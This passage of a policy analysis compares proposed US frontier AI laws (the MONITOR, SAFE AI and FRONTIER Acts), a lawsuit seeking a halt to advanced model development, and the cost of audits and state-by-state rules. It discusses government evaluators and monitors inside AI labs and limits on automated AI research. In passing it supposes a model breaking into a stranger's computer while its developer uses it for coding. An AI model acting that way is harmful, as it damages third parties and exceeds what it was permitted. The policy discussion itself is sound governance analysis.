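The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then refuse a release instead of having to withdraw a model that people already depend on. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's temporary restrictions on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest how that works, though a licensing law would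 make the process depend less on who is president.

Requiring a licence would not settle whether the developer must prove a model safe or the regulator must prove it dangerous when tests can't rule out a very rare failure. That choice may matter more than whether the law calls the decision a licence. Putting the burden on the developer could keep a useful model off the market for years, but putting it on the regulator would let through models that nobody understands.

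### What the SAFE AI Act would add

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, so it is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Its sponsors want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

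Hashim and colleagues call this proposal the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them to customers or used them internally. This addresses harm that can occur without any customers, such as a model breaking into a stranger's computer while its developer is using it to write code.

Before he introduced his own bill, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that a related idea, independent monitors inside AI companies, was one of the most promising suggestions. An evaluator who works in the building can ask the engineers why a test failed, but may come to adopt their views after spending every day with them, which is a reason to rotate evaluators between companies.

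The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework proposed by OpenAI and warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

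Suppose those five laboratories each produce eight models or major updates a year, and each review takes five specialists six weeks. The reviews would then take 1,200 weeks of specialists' work a year. The 33 specialists that CAISI's $10 million could pay for would provide about 1,500 weeks, which is enough. But if the laboratories between them also submitted 40 versions a year for internal use, the reviews would take 2,400 weeks in total. CAISI would have to grow, do shorter reviews or make companies wait.

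The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. But the new liability might not apply if a thief told a model to empty a stranger's bank account, or if someone used a model to design a virus, because the user would have intended the action.

The new liability, like any other, would do little to prevent losses larger than a developer could pay for. The power to block a model matters more for those losses, because it doesn't depend on how much money the developer has.

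Under the most unusual provision, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal in the table deals directly with an AI system that builds its own successor.

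A limit on inputs would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but it could allow much more growth than it appears to. If CAISI allowed training compute to double each year and algorithms became five times as efficient in one year, a developer could do the equivalent of ten times as much training. A limit on capabilities would account for better algorithms, but CAISI would need a measure that developers couldn't easily manipulate, and the dispute over perplexity shows how hard that is to find.

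The Act's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, the delayed measures would start in September 2028. Eighteen months before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Some delay is reasonable because CAISI has to hire people and write standards, but Congress could shorten it by starting with tests that companies already run.

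None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

All three would also have limited reach abroad. The House text of the original FRONTIER Act covered AI in "interstate and foreign commerce". Congress can keep a foreign model off the American market, but it can't make a Chinese laboratory let an American evaluator test a model used only in China. Chip controls may slow such a laboratory, but they don't require it to test its models.

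### Asking a court for a halt

No American statute gives the public a clear right to stop a company from developing a more capable model. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

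Such an order would avoid the main weakness of liability, because the plaintiffs wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe or find a company that could pay for the damage. But California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property. A small chance of death next year may be a huge expected harm, but it doesn't meet that requirement. The law also doesn't provide for damages, so a victory would stop the companies without compensating anyone.

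The judge would then face the same question as a licensing agency, with less expertise and no staff of engineers. A complete halt would block safe and dangerous models alike. A narrower order would have to define "most advanced" and specify what evidence would let a company resume, and courts are often reluctant to run an industry. I think the plaintiffs are unlikely to win the halt they ask for, but the suit could still produce useful evidence if the judge lets it proceed far enough for them to demand internal documents.

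### Cost and fragmentation

Companies and their allies object that these rules cost too much and differ from state to state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection to the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in a federal proposal. Sharing data does carry a risk, since an auditor with detailed knowledge of a model is another target for thieves. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let developers leave trade secrets and security details out of their public reports, but auditors would still need to see some of that information.

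An audit's value depends on how much risk it removes. A $30 million audit pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.03 percentage points. No one has measured well how much AI audits reduce such risks, so neither the companies nor their critics can show that the figure is too high or too low.

The complaint about different state rules is strongest for smaller developers. If each of the 50 states required separate paperwork costing $2 million a year, a company with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 17% of it on paperwork. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They also set lighter requirements for smaller developers.

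So far the paperwork burden is much smaller than 50 separate sets of state rules would create. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and a company can reuse most of a document when the rules are similar. States could reduce the burden further by accepting a single federal report. SB 53 already allows California to accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own.

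Some federal proposals would have solved the problem by overriding state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

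Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models. That could be a good trade if the federal rule is strong, but under a weak rule companies would get uniformity while the public lost protection. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill Anthropic circulated would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

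None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Companies would still face more than one regulator, but a weak federal standard would do less damage because a state could add to it. States could also try different rules and learn which ones work, as long as they publish enough about the results for others to compare them.

Supporters of private verifiers also think competition would help regulation keep up. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that even perfect rules won't work if they can't change, and called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. For ordinary accidents, a regulator could compare each verifier's record with what happened to the models it approved. But every verifier would probably have the same perfect record on catastrophes until one of them made a disastrous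 mistake.
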